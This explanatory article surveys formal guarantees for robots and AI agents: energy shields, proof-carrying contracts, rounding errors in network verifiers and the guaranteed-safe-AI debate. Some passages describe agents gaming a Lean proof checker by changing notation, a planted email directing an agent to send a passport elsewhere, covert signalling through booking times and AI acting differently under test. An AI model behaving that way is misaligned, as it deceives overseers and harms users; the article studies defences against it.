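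The larger loss is that components become harder to reuse. In ordinary refinement, developers can put a component that meets its contract into any system that satisfies the contract's assumptions. A measured probability also depends on how often different situations occur, so it may not hold in another system. To reuse it, developers have to show that the new system produces similar situations or collect new data.

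For a taxiing aircraft, the resulting guarantee would be that, with a stated confidence, at least a certain proportion of runs stay on the taxiway. It would apply only if conditions are like those of the tests and the aircraft moves as the model describes. Guaranteeing a high proportion requires many tests. To show with 99.9% confidence that fewer than one run in a million breaks the contract, developers would need about 6.9 million independent test runs without a failure.

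## Robots and software agents run by large models

Verifiers can check a control network over its whole state space if the network has a few thousand parameters, but OpenVLA, which steers robot arms, has seven billion. It is a vision-language-action model, a policy that turns camera images and an instruction such as "plug in the connector" into robot motion. Software agents run on large language models and act by calling tools that send emails, book hotels or make payments.

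No verifier can show that a large model's policy stays inside a control envelope for every image or sentence it might receive, but one part of the refinement argument doesn't need that proof. A mechanism that passes on only permitted actions, like the shield on the highway network, enforces its specification whatever the policy's weights are. With a large model, the difficulty is in writing a specification that is precise enough to prove and still worth proving.

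### A robot arm that cannot add energy of its own

The large model OpenVLA may take a fifth of a second to produce an output, and in that time a connector can jam and the force on it can rise sharply. *PaCo-VLA* (Cao, Li and You, 2026) therefore does not let the model control the motors directly. The model selects the target object and the stage of the task, and proposes how the arm should respond to contact. A shield that runs 250 times per second determines how much of the proposal to apply.

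The arm's controller makes it behave like a mass held by a spring and a damper. On each axis,

M × acceleration + D × velocity + K × displacement = contact force

where displacement is the distance from the arm's reference position. The model proposes the mass M, the damping D and the stiffness K. A low K lets the arm give way, and a high K makes it hold its position.

Changing these values during contact can add energy. With K = 200 N/m, a spring stretched by 5 cm stores 0.25 J. If K jumps to 1,200 N/m while the spring is stretched, it stores 1.5 J, and the arm can release the extra 1.25 J into whatever it is touching. The shield limits such changes in three steps:

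1. It clips M, D and K to fixed ranges, such as 0 to 2,000 for K.
2. It requires 2D − (M − M_old)/Δt to be at least 4, where M_old is the previous mass and Δt is 0.004 s. Raising M from 2 to 5 therefore needs a D of at least 377. If D cannot go high enough, the shield reduces the increase in M.
3. It pays for increases in M and K from an "energy tank", an account that the damper's losses refill. If the account cannot cover the cost, the shield applies only part of the change.

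Suppose the tank holds 10 J, of which 0.5 J must remain, and the arm could be up to 20 cm from its reference position. Raising K by 1,000 N/m could then add 20 J. The shield would deduct 24 J for the full change, including a 20% margin, but only 9.5 J is available, so it applies about 40% of the change.

Cao and colleagues prove that the applied values stay in range for any finite proposals. They also prove that the total energy in the virtual mass, the spring and the tank never grows by more than the energy added by the contact, plus a numerical error term. The proof assumes that displacement and velocity stay within stated limits, and that the arm adds no energy while M, D and K are constant. It assumes nothing about the model, so the bound holds even if the proposals are random or hostile.

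Limiting the energy the arm adds does not limit the force it exerts. At the highest permitted stiffness, holding the arm 2 cm away from its reference position takes 40 N, even though the arm adds no energy. The robot's hard limit for sideways force is 25 N. A separate monitor stops the arm when a sensor measures more than that, but only after the force has occurred, and the theorem does not cover it.

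The test results show the same gap. In 1,000 trials with hostile proposals, the condition in step 2 failed 50.5% of the time without the shield and never with it. In 192 simulated attempts to insert a connector, PaCo-VLA succeeded more often than five conventional controllers but had the lowest safety rate of the six, at 95.3%, because nine attempts broke a limit. None of the nine violated the energy condition, so they must have exceeded the limits on force or torque.

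The table compares PaCo-VLA's task success with the best alternative in each test:

| Test | Trials per method | Best alternative | Its successes | PaCo-VLA's successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated connector, conventional controllers | 192 | Energy tank | 26.0% | 31.8% |
| Simulation, policies that command motion directly | 144 | π0.5 | 26.4% | 73.6% |
| Simulated wiping | 144 | Same controller without target selection | 6.3% | 97.2% |
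| Real connector | 30 | Energy tank | 18 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
| Real charging plug for an electric car | 30 | π0.5 | 4 of 30 | 17 of 30 |

In the 90 trials with the real connector, no method reached even the warning threshold for force. That is encouraging, but the trials used only one fixture and one robot.

In another experiment, the simulated robot completed 141 of 144 tasks when given correct images and instructions. It completed none when the researchers named the wrong object, contradicted the instruction or masked the image, but it stayed within every safety limit in all 144 trials of each kind. The shield's guarantee covers the safety limits whether or not the arm is doing the right task.

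### Permitted moves that lead nowhere

In the proofs for cars, the invariant ensured that a safe action, usually braking, was always available. A household robot sent to fetch something can also stop safely, but then it doesn't complete its task. *A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "safe dead end" for a move that passes every check when the robot makes it but leaves the policy no chance of completing the task safely.

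They ask how a robot should choose its next move if it counts only those futures in which it completes the task within its safety limits. Their first theorem gives the ideal weight of each move a:

weight(a) ∝ π(a) × exp(βR(a) − λC(a)) × Z(a)

Here π(a) is the probability that the policy chooses move a, R and C are the move's immediate reward and safety cost, and β and λ are their weights. Z(a) adds up the safe and successful futures that could follow a if the same policy kept choosing the moves. If β and λ are zero, Z(a) is the probability of safe completion after a.

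Suppose a policy moves forward with probability 0.7 and turns with probability 0.3. It completes the task safely in 10% of cases after moving forward and in 40% after turning. Multiplying these probabilities gives weights of 0.07 for moving forward and 0.12 for turning, so turning is better, although the policy moves forward more often. If moving forward led to a safe dead end, its weight would be zero. Another controller might still succeed from there, because Z describes only what this policy would do.

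A robot cannot calculate Z exactly, since it would have to consider every possible future. The practical method, VICS-G, uses a rough substitute. It usually lets the policy's choice stand, but intervenes when, for example, the policy repeats a move that has just failed or caused a collision. When it intervenes, it compares up to 12 candidate moves using a score that combines the policy's preference, the estimated safety of the next step and a term based on recent events.

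A second theorem states when such a substitute works. If the viable candidates outscore any remaining dead ends, and the differences between their scores are wrong by at most ε, the chosen move is within ε of the best viable candidate left in the comparison. Nobody has shown that VICS-G's scores meet these conditions. The method also has no protection against a dead end that looks normal, because such a dead end never triggers the comparison.

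Nguyen and colleagues tested it in simulated homes on three tasks: picking up an object, finding one and fetching one. For each task they used two versions of a policy, one trained for success and one also trained for safety, with 160 to 200 episodes per method. RCD is a comparison method that considers the safety of only the next step. Cost is the average safety cost per episode, as recorded by the simulator.

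| Task and training | Success: policy alone | Success: RCD | Success: VICS-G | Cost: policy alone | Cost: RCD | Cost: VICS-G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up, success | 89.4% | 77.5% | 89.4% | 1.66 | 0.93 | 1.63 |
| Pick up, safety | 92.5% | 85.0% | 93.1% | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.34 |
| Find, success | 78.0% | 67.5% | 75.5% | 7.97 | 0.93 | 3.39 |
| Find, safety | 85.0% | 81.5% | 85.0% | 1.12 | 0.26 | 0.86 |
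| Fetch, success | 48.8% | 30.8% | 51.2% | 15.05 | 2.97 | 10.78 |
| Fetch, safety | 57.0% | 36.6% | 55.8% | 3.47 | 1.74 | 3.01 |

RCD has the lowest cost throughout, partly because its episodes end sooner and more often in failure. VICS-G reduces cost by 2% to 57% and keeps success close to the policy's own rate. The term for future prospects doesn't fully explain these results. When the researchers removed it, costs rose in four of the six settings, but in the setting "Find, success" cost fell and success rose.

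Few episodes were entirely safe. In a test on the fetching task with slightly disturbed movements, the policy alone completed 55.1% of the tasks, but only 28.6% without any violation. An extended VICS-G, which also used feedback on how the last movement had turned out, raised these figures to 55.7% and 28.9%. In another experiment, the robot could once per episode choose between up to three moves after simulating four possible futures for each. This raised violation-free successes from 48 to 52 of 172 episodes (27.9% to 30.2%).

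The theorems in this work are about ranking moves, and none bounds how often the robot causes harm. VICS-G also uses safety costs and target distances from a simulator, and a real robot would have to estimate them.

### Permissions that depend on other agents

When several agents share a space, the safety of one agent's action can depend on what the others do at the same moment. Suppose two robots meet at a narrow doorway and the only unsafe outcome is that both enter at once. If each robot may take only actions that are safe regardless of what the other does, both must wait forever.

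Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli (2026), in *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, solve this with promises. If the second robot's shield makes it wait, the first robot's shield can let it enter. A contract contains one promise per agent, and each agent may rely on the promises of the others. To rule out promises that justify one another without anyone being able to keep them, a program checks the whole contract at once:

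1. It starts with every possible state of the world and of the promises.
2. It removes each state in which some agent has broken its promise.
3. It removes each state in which no set of separate permissions keeps every combination of permitted actions within the remaining states.
4. It repeats step 3 until nothing changes.

The contract is valid if the starting state survives and the promises together imply the overall safety requirement. The theorem is that agents that stay within their permissions under a valid contract will always meet this requirement. The proof is an induction like the one for the toy car, with the surviving states as the invariant. The agents do not need to communicate while they act if each can work out its own permissions from what it observes.

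In one test, two agents hold doors open by standing on pressure plates while a third runs through to a goal. To be safe, the runner must always be able to get back until it reaches the goal. Without promises from the holders, the runner's shield has to keep it out of the doorways, because a holder might step off its plate. The contract makes the holders stay on their plates, so the runner can cross.

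Adalat and colleagues used six simulated environments. In three of them, no set of separate permissions could enforce the requirement without promises. Where ordinary shields worked, contracts led to higher rewards, which approached those of a centrally controlled team. Finding contracts can take a long search. For a line of cars, the program examined 12,001 candidates and found 22 valid contracts.

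The agents in these tests were small networks, but a large model could replace them because the permissions do not depend on the networks. The method needs a finite model of the world that includes everything that could happen next, and every agent must have a shield. A delivery robot from another company, with no guarantee on its behavior, would have to be treated as part of the environment, free to enter the doorway at any time.

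### Making an agent prove each action

Software agents often work for one party while another runs them, and a malicious email or web page can divert them from their instructions. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes requiring an agent to prove that each action respects an agreed contract before taking it. The proposal builds on proof-carrying code, a 1997 method in which a program comes with a safety proof that the recipient checks before running the program.

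Their main example is a family that hires a travel agency's agent to book three hotel nights and obtain a visa. The contract limits spending to €2,000, allows the passport to go only to the consulate, and requires every hotel to be rated at least 7 out of 10. An AI model gives the ratings, using a prompt that both sides have agreed on. The agency receives €300 if the agent completes the job within 30 days.

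The agent runs inside the "Airlock", a closed environment from which it can reach the world only through the contract's tools. Each action then takes five steps:

1. The Airlock shows the agent the records it is allowed to see. These exclude the passport's contents.
2. The agent requests a tool call, such as booking a hotel for €900, and supplies a proof.
3. The Airlock works out for itself what the proof has to establish, using the contract and a model of the tool.
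4. A small program, the kernel of the theorem prover Lean, checks the proof.
5. If the proof is valid, the Airlock carries out the call. Otherwise nothing happens, and the agent receives an error message and can try something else.

The model of a tool is a relation D(i, s, s′). It lists every state s′ that could occur during a call with input i from state s, including failures, delays and changes the call did not cause. Let C be the contract's constraint and v what the agent can see. The agent has to prove that, for every state s that satisfies C and looks like v,

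(some s′ satisfies D(i, s, s′)) ∧ (every s′ with D(i, s, s′) satisfies C)

This is the weakest precondition from the refinement calculus, applied to one tool call. The first part excludes miracles, which here are calls that have no outcome in the model. The second part means that nothing the call might do breaks the contract.

A proof must cover every state the agent cannot rule out, so hiding information makes proofs harder. If the family hid the total spent so far, the agent could not prove any payment safe, because the budget might already be used up. The Airlock also continues its routine work while the agent looks for a proof, so the proof must remain valid for a stated number of those routine steps.

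In an invented session, the agent tries to book a hotel that pays the agency a commission. The call fails because the hotel has no rating, so no proof is possible. The agent requests a rating and gets a 5, then asks again and gets the same recorded 5. Later it receives an email with instructions to send the passport to x@visa.io, and that call also fails because the address is not the consulate's. The Airlock stops both calls without detecting the conflict of interest or the planted instruction.

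The Airlock writes the statement to be proved, which matters because agents could otherwise change its meaning. Ciliberto and colleagues report that agents have already exploited a Lean submission system by changing its notation, so that a valid proof established something trivial. Vehicle guards against the same kind of mismatch in proofs about networks.

### Three hotel nights within a budget

The payment tool is an example of how the proof connects to real money. The Airlock keeps a ledger with one entry for each payment, listing the payee and a limit. The limits must add up to at most €2,000. To pay a hotel up to q euros, the tool adds an entry with limit q before it asks the payment provider to authorise that amount.

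If the ledger's total is b, the agent only has to prove b + q ≤ 2,000 for a payment of q. It can book the first night for €900, because 0 + 900 ≤ 2,000, and the other two for €500 each, which brings the total to €1,900. It cannot prove that another payment of €150 is allowed, because the total would be €2,050. A fixed limit of €600 per night would also protect the budget, but it would have rejected the first booking, although the three nights together cost less than €2,000.

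The order of the two actions is essential. If the tool added entries only when receipts arrived, the agent could authorise three payments of €900 while the ledger still showed zero, and the hotels could charge €2,700.

The ledger is only a record, and the family cares about what the hotels charge. For each payment, let r be the limit in the ledger, u the limit the provider has authorised and a the amount charged. The records describe the world correctly if

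a ≤ u ≤ r

for every payment. Adding up the payments, the total charged is at most the ledger's total, which is at most €2,000.

The second inequality holds because the tool writes each entry before requesting the authorisation and never lowers the entry afterwards, provided that only the Airlock can use the account. The first inequality depends on the payment provider. If the provider let hotels exceed their limits by 10%, charges could reach €2,090 while the ledger still showed €1,900. No proof about the Airlock's code can exclude this, so the tool would have to record each limit with the extra 10% included.

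### What the theorem assumes

The central theorem is that the constraint holds at every instant from the start of the contract until the contract closes, for any sequence of requests and proposed proofs. The proof is again an induction over steps, and a version of it has been checked in Lean. The theorem is about the Airlock's records and needs the first four assumptions in the table. The next two assumptions extend it to the world, and the last allows developers to justify the tools once, regardless of which agent will use them.

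| Assumption | What has to be true | In the payment example |
|---|---|---|
| Sound checking | The checker accepts only valid proofs | Lean's kernel has no relevant error |
| Coverage | The model of each tool includes everything that can happen to the records during a call | A payment adds at most its own entry |
| Start and control | The Airlock's own steps start the contract correctly and never break the constraint | The ledger starts empty, and no routine step adds a payment |
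| Execution | The Airlock runs exactly the call whose proof it checked | Nobody can change the amount after the check |
| Fidelity | The records remain true of the world | a ≤ u ≤ r for every payment |
| Adequacy | The constraint on the records implies the protection the parties want | The hotels charge at most €2,000 in total |
| Isolation | The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent has no access to the payment account |

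Fidelity is a refinement condition. It relates states of the world to records, as Abadi and Lamport's mappings relate concrete states to abstract ones, and every step has to preserve the relation. A refinement proof normally compares two written descriptions, but here one side is the world. Proving anything about the payment provider therefore requires a description of it, and the proof applies to the real provider only if it behaves as described.

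The agent does not have to prove that a safe action will remain available afterwards, because the Airlock's routine steps serve as a fallback controller. In another example, an agent runs computing jobs on a budget, and the constraint reserves enough money to shut them down. Suppose the budget is €1,000, the jobs cost €2 per minute, stopping them takes up to 10 minutes, and the Airlock checks every 5 minutes. The jobs may run for another 15 minutes after a check and cost another €30, so the Airlock can leave them running only while the bill is at most €970. The car that pulled over reserved its braking distance in the same way.

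This guarantees that the agent obeys the constraint, but not that it reaches the goal. The travel agent could book the first two nights for €1,950 and leave €50 for the third. Every payment would have a valid proof, but the family would probably have paid for a trip that the agent cannot complete. After 30 days the Airlock would return the €300 held for the agency, but not the €1,950. This is a safe dead end in the sense of Nguyen and colleagues. The family could prevent it with another constraint, such as keeping €300 in reserve for each night not yet booked, but someone would have to think of it before signing.

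Ciliberto and colleagues have not yet tested how well agents work under such contracts. An agent that cannot find a proof cannot act, and no procedure can decide every statement that a contract might require. They reply that the agent can leave the proofs to a separate prover and that most payments and bookings need only simple arithmetic. This is plausible, since an AI coding tool wrote the Lean proofs in a few minutes in the drone study by Vin and colleagues. More complicated contracts, with hidden information and many possible outcomes, are a harder test.

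### Requirements without a formal statement

Developers can prove a bound on a robot's energy or an agent's spending because both are numbers in a formal model, but "do not harm the person" has no accepted formal statement. A robot arm that adds no energy can still spill hot coffee on someone or hand a child a knife. Developers can prohibit particular actions, such as moving a knife near a person, but each rule covers only the danger its author had in mind. The rule also depends on a neural network to recognise the knife and the person in camera images, and the evidence of how reliably such networks do this is statistical.

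The requirement "do what the user meant" raises the same problem for software. Ciliberto and colleagues give the example of a contract that requires a flight and a hotel but doesn't require their dates to match. An agent could satisfy every clause and still book a useless trip. They suggest using AI models to draft contracts, explain them in ordinary language and search for outcomes that satisfy the clauses but nobody would want. The parties could then correct the contract before signing. This should catch many mistakes, but there is no proof that the search has found them all.

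For judgements that no formula can express, they rely on an agreed expert, such as the model that rates the hotels. The contract treats the expert's rating as correct by definition, so the proof that the agent booked only hotels rated 7 or higher holds even if a hotel got its rating with a misleading description. They acknowledge this and recommend testing the expert with borderline and deliberately deceptive cases. They also point out that a contract can serve both parties but harm someone else, and that enforcing the contract would not prevent that harm.

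Open-ended tasks add another difficulty, because the environment model keeps changing. A few equations can describe the motion of the other cars on a highway. A robot told to tidy a kitchen, however, may encounter a pan of hot oil, a cat or a broken glass, none of which would be covered by a model of only plates and cups. Similarly, a software agent that starts using a new service needs a model of that service and evidence that the model is right. Refinement can guarantee only what the current model covers, but robots and software agents are useful partly because they can handle situations outside it.

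Ciliberto and colleagues propose reusable modules. Each contains the tools for one service, models of those tools, the proofs and the conditions the service must meet. A record of who vouches for each condition shows which contracts need review when a payment provider changes its rules. This suits payments and bookings, where companies publish terms and can accept responsibility for them. It is less suited to robots, because nobody can vouch for how a cat, for example, will behave around them.

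In October 2026, Zheng and colleagues published a research agenda for physical systems that contain large models. They do not expect to be able to verify the models themselves, because the models are too large and their tasks too open-ended to specify. They want large models to act as assistants that interpret scenes, suggest plans and draft specifications. An explicit model of objects and their relations would connect the large models to the rest of the system, so that other programs could check plans against rules. A monitor and a verified fallback controller would protect the system during operation, as in the example of the car that pulled over.

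This would address one weakness of PaCo-VLA, whose shield checks energy but has no rules about which object the arm should touch. Zheng and colleagues say the accuracy of the scene model is an open problem, as are writing specifications, combining proofs with test results, and keeping a system certified as its models and surroundings change.

The plans for software agents are more specific. Ciliberto and colleagues call for experiments that measure whether contracts capture what people want, whether agents find proofs in time and how much overhead the arrangement adds. They want the results to include completed tasks as well as violations, because an Airlock that rejected every request would have no violations. Their current theorem covers one agent under one contract, and they have announced a second paper on agents that share resources or pass work to subcontractors.

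## What the proofs leave out

The proof about a software agent's payments holds only if the agent's records match the world. The proofs for cars, aircraft and robots have similar limits. Most treat computer arithmetic as exact. They cover each run separately, which leaves out secrecy and, in practice, often progress. Each applies to one fixed set of weights and relies on a specification and an environment model that may be wrong.

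### Exact proofs and rounded numbers

Most network verifiers treat a network as a function on real numbers, but a computer rounds the result of every operation to a number it can store. The usual 32-bit format keeps about seven significant digits, so the gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size, from about 0.0000001 near 1 to 0.0625 near a million.

Suppose a network for the toy car adds 1,000,000 to the position p in its first layer, subtracts 1,000,000 in its second, and multiplies the result by −0.8. In exact arithmetic this is the safe rule v = −0.8p, so a verifier would accept the network. But when the car is 4 cm from the wall (p = 0.04), a 32-bit computer rounds 1,000,000.04 to 1,000,000.0625. The subtraction then gives 0.0625 instead of 0.04, so the car drives towards the wall at 5 cm/s and is 1 cm past it after one second.

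In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) produced this kind of error in image classifiers. Murray started with a formally verified program that certifies an image if no change up to a size r can alter the network's answer. The program takes the winning class's lead m over each other class, and a bound L on how fast that lead can shrink as the image changes. It certifies the image if m > L × r for every other class.

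Murray added a million to the values in a late layer of a network that reads handwritten digits, and cancelled the addition in the next layer. The network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, down from 98.40%, and the program still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 images. For 24 of those, Murray found an image within the permitted distance that the network classified differently. Similar changes to two other networks led to at least 204 and 370 false certificates.

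Networks that nobody had tampered with did much better. Murray's search found no false certificates for them at the usual values of r, and those it found at other values involved changes of about two millionths or less, far too small to matter. Rounding is therefore mainly a danger when someone untrustworthy supplies the weights, or when a network only just meets its contract.

The order of operations also affects the result, because the computer rounds after each addition, and graphics processors may change that order from one run to the next. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, built networks whose behavior changes with the precision or order of the arithmetic. One of them classified 98.11% of images correctly at one precision and 0.11% at another. Every verifier they tested missed some of these networks.

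Developers could instead verify the program code, including its rounding. Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025), in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, tried eight software verifiers on 912 programs, ranging from single functions to networks with up to 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict on 11% of the programs and a wrong one on 3%.

One example is the function x/(|x| + 1), which some networks use in place of ReLU. In exact arithmetic it never falls as x rises, but in 32-bit arithmetic it drops from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003. A proof that relies on the function never falling therefore does not apply to code that computes it in 32-bit arithmetic.

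### Allowing for rounding

Murray's remedy is to calculate how much damage rounding could do and subtract it from the lead. The new check is

m̂ − L × r − (E₁ + E₂) > 0

where m̂ is the lead the computer calculates, E₁ bounds the rounding error in that lead, and E₂ bounds the rounding error in the lead for every image within distance r. This check rejected all the false certificates. The table shows the percentage of test examples it certified. The last column uses extra measurements from running the network at higher precision before deployment, which give tighter bounds.

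| Task | Exact arithmetic assumed | Rounding included | With extra measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 82.88% | 76.76% | 81.62% |
| Characters, 62 classes (EMNIST) | 86.17% | 85.01% | 85.66% |
| Characters, 47 classes (EMNIST) | 77.75% | 74.06% | 76.24% |

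The photograph network loses the most, although the 62-class character network has the same architecture. Rounding errors grow with the size of the numbers a network processes. The photographs are about 207 times as large as the changes the certificate has to cover, compared with 35 times for the characters.

Murray's bound holds for any order of additions within a layer, which covers one of the weaknesses that Szász and colleagues exploited. However, the machine-checked proof assumes a fixed order. The Python program that performs the check is unverified. The method certified nothing at 16-bit precision, which is a serious limitation because chip makers increasingly favour formats of 16 or even 8 bits.

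For a control network, rounding adds to the tolerance ε that the system proof must allow for. The Segway group only tested how large this error was, and a bound like Murray's could replace that test with a proof.

Provably robust networks are possible even with limited precision. In *Floating-Point Neural Networks Are Provably Robust Universal Approximators*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) proved that for any robust classifier on rounded numbers, there is a network that gives exactly the same answers and has a simple robustness proof. The theorem does not show how to find that network by training.

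A runtime monitor avoids much of the problem because it checks the number the network actually produced, however the computer rounded to get it. But the monitor also calculates with rounded numbers. *VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) solved this with a chain of tools that turns a proved KeYmaera X model into a machine-code monitor, with a proof for each step.

Their example is a robot in a corridor that may drive at up to speed V if its distance to the nearest obstacle is at least TV, where T is the longest time between decisions. The compiled monitor stores each quantity as a range that must contain the exact value. Suppose TV is 0.2 m and the calculated distance lies between 0.199 and 0.201 m. The exact distance could be less than 0.2 m, so the monitor stops the robot, which the model always permits. Rounding can therefore cause an unnecessary stop but not a collision.

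Bohrer and colleagues still have to trust some parts, including the solver that KeYmaera X uses for arithmetic. They also assume that the unverified controller cannot overwrite the monitor's memory.

### How a refinement can reveal a secret

Consider a program that receives a secret bit and outputs a bit. Its specification permits either output whatever the secret is, so someone who sees the output cannot work out the secret. An implementation that always outputs the secret refines this specification, because each of its runs is permitted:

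| Secret | Output | In the specification | In the implementation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Permitted | Occurs |
| 0 | 1 | Permitted | Never occurs |
| 1 | 0 | Permitted | Never occurs |
| 1 | 1 | Permitted | Occurs |

No single run is at fault. The secret leaks because two of the runs can no longer happen.

*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) introduced a theory of such requirements. An ordinary property is a set of permitted runs, and a system satisfies it if all the system's runs are in that set. A hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems, each described by the set of all its runs, so it can require that certain runs exist or that different runs agree.

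Refinement removes runs, so a hyperproperty survives every refinement exactly when it is subset-closed. *Journey Beyond Full Abstraction* (2018) calls a hyperproperty subset-closed if, whenever it permits a set of runs, it also permits every subset of that set. Any other hyperproperty permits some system but forbids a refinement of it that has fewer runs. Every ordinary property is subset-closed.

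Refinement preserves some forms of secrecy but can break others. A strict version requires any two runs with the same public inputs to have the same public outputs, whatever the secrets. Removing runs cannot create a pair with different outputs, so refinement preserves this version. The specification in the table does not satisfy it, because the same secret can lead to different outputs. It satisfies only a weaker version, in which every possible output can occur with every possible secret. That version requires certain runs to exist, so a refinement can break it by removing them.

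Promises about averages can fail in the same way. Suppose half of a service's runs respond in 0.5 seconds and half in 1.4 seconds, so the average is 0.95 seconds. An implementation that produces only the slow runs refines the service, but its average is 1.4 seconds.

The problem matters for learned components because an envelope deliberately leaves choices open, and a policy can use those choices to pass on information. For example, a travel agent's contract might allow it to book at any time of day. An agent with access to the family's highest acceptable price could signal it to a hotel by booking in the morning or in the afternoon, and every payment would still have a valid proof. The Airlock protects against this mainly by hiding confidential records from the agent.

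Developers can specify the strict version of secrecy from the start, so that refinement preserves it. They can also check the finished system by self-composition, which means running two copies side by side with the same public inputs but different secrets, and proving that their outputs always agree. Agreement is an ordinary property of the pair, so existing provers can handle it. *Verifying Hyperproperties with TLA* (Lamport and Schneider, 2021) extended the technique to a larger class of hyperproperties. For a neural network, the verifier would have to analyse two copies at once, which doubles the number of units and can make the search much longer.

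The same reasoning applies beyond security. *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties* (Finkbeiner, 2025) counts robustness among the requirements that depend on comparing several runs. Murray's certificates are an example, since they compare the network's answer to an image with its answers to all the neighbouring images.

### Why progress needs its own proof

Safety envelopes usually do not require a system to make progress, that is, to eventually do its job. Teuber and colleagues note that a car that always brakes fully would satisfy their cruise-control envelope.

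To prove progress, developers need a quantity that keeps shrinking until the system reaches its goal. Suppose the toy car has to get within 1 m of the wall, and each decision lasts exactly one second. Besides p + v > 0, the network's contract could require v ≤ −0.5p whenever p is at least 1 m. Each decision then at least halves the distance, so a car that starts at 10 m is within 1 m after at most four seconds. The condition p + v > 0 still keeps it from hitting the wall. Both conditions are linear, so a network verifier can check them together.

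The deadline turns the goal into a safety property, because a car that misses it has visibly failed after four seconds. The usual argument then shows that the result also holds for any refinement.

The fallback controller must also meet the progress condition. If a monitor replaces every rejected velocity with zero, the car remains safe but may never arrive. Progress also depends more than safety does on other people and vehicles. No controller can guarantee that a car arrives if the car ahead may stop and block the road forever. A progress proof therefore needs assumptions about cooperation that a safety proof doesn't need.

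### Checking a network again after retraining

When developers retrain a network, the system proof stays valid because it refers only to the network's contract, but they must prove again that the network meets that contract. Checking one aircraft network took between 15 minutes and five and a half hours, and checking the highway car's retrained network took almost two hours. These times are short enough for a team that retrains every night but too long for a robot that learns continuously.

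The old proof is sometimes enough after retraining. The toy car's rule v = −0.8p leaves a margin of p + v = 0.2p. If retraining changes the weight from −0.8 to −0.81, the output changes by 0.01p and the margin is still 0.19p, so the contract holds without a new search. In general, developers can reuse the old proof if they can show that the new network's output differs from the old one's by less than the old margin everywhere. With larger changes, an incremental verifier can start from its previous division of the problem into cases, but it still has to check each case, and it saves little work if retraining has changed which units are active.

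Faster calculations also help, because after every retraining Murray's method needs a new bound on how much each layer can stretch its input. For the photograph network, calculating these bounds with exact fractions took tens of hours. Murray's version, which uses rounded arithmetic and tracks the rounding error, produced nearly identical bounds in 19.5 seconds.

The surroundings can also change, for example when a new obstacle appears. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (2026) describes a way to repair a proof locally. The proof is a certificate, a learned function of the system's state that must satisfy certain inequalities. The repair adjusts only the last layer of this function, in a region around the new danger.

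The inequalities must hold at infinitely many states, but a computer can check only finitely many. The method therefore checks a grid of states and requires a safety margin at each. If the checked quantity changes by at most 2 per metre and every state is within 5 cm of a grid point, a margin of 0.1 at the grid points is enough for all the states between them. The number of grid points grows exponentially with the number of state variables, so it is important to keep the repair local.

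Developers who use a monitor or a shield avoid the question. A neural network that processes camera images is the hardest case. Developers have only test results for it, and they have to collect new ones after retraining.

### The debate about guaranteed safe AI

A proof cannot show that a specification expresses what people want, or that an environment model matches the world. For example, the highway simulator's brake action could make the car accelerate. Camera networks have no formula for correct output, and a payment provider may not behave as a tool's model describes.

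*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024) proposes making proofs the basis for the safety of powerful AI. The approach has three parts: a world model that describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a specification of which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the AI meets the specification in the model. The guarantee could be probabilistic, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm compared with what would happen if the AI did nothing.

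One argument for this approach is that testing can miss failures. The highway network drove 1,000 trips without a crash and still had thousands of unsafe regions. A highly capable AI may find actions that no tester thought of, and might behave differently when it recognises a test. A proof covers every action in the model, and people can check it without trusting the AI that wrote it. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple adds that a proof checker is much harder to trick than a set of tests, because a proof must cover all cases. AI also reduces the effort needed to produce proofs, which used to be the main practical obstacle.

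Opponents can accept all of this and still object to the world model. Nobody has equations for how a patient, a financial market or an electorate will respond to an AI's actions, as engineers do for braking distances. A powerful AI would affect the world largely through people, and only observation can show whether a model of people is right. The guarantee would therefore rest on the same kind of statistical evidence that proofs were supposed to improve on.

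Optimisation makes errors in the model more dangerous. Suppose a world model is wrong about only one plan in 10,000. This would hardly matter for an AI that picked a plan at random. An AI that compares 100,000 plans will come across about ten that the model gets wrong, and a plan whose drawbacks are missing from the model tends to look better than it is. The AI may therefore choose one of the few plans for which the proof is worthless. This danger grows with capability, because a more capable AI compares more plans.

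One reply is that a world model only has to include everything that could happen, not predict what will. The highway proof needs no theory of how people drive because it allows every acceleration the other car can physically manage. But including more possibilities requires more cautious behavior. Without a limit on how hard the car ahead can brake, for example, the RSS rule requires much larger gaps. A model of a market or an electorate that included every possible reaction would probably leave no useful action that anyone could prove safe.

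Another reply is that the system can compare the model with reality while running, as the highway car's shield would normally do. The corridor robot's monitor, for example, checks whether the measured movement is consistent with the robot's top speed. This works when the system can still reach a safe state after a mismatch, as a robot can by stopping. It doesn't help if an agent has already published confidential data, because the disclosure can't be undone.

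Supporters can also point out that every safety argument has assumptions. Test results apply only if future conditions resemble the tests, and testers seldom state precisely what counts as a resemblance. A proof makes its assumptions explicit, so that others can challenge them. In *Safeguarded AI*, a plan for a British research programme, Ammann expects trust to depend increasingly on specifications and assumptions as AI takes over the search for proofs. The programme is therefore developing tools that help people find hidden assumptions and unusual cases. These tools should catch many mistakes, but they offer little protection against an effect that neither the people nor the AI systems know about.

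The objection is convincing for an AI with open-ended influence over society, but much weaker for software, whose environment is mostly other software and hardware that people designed. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. Expert attackers spent a long time trying to break into vehicles with formally verified components, including a manned helicopter, and the components withstood the attacks.

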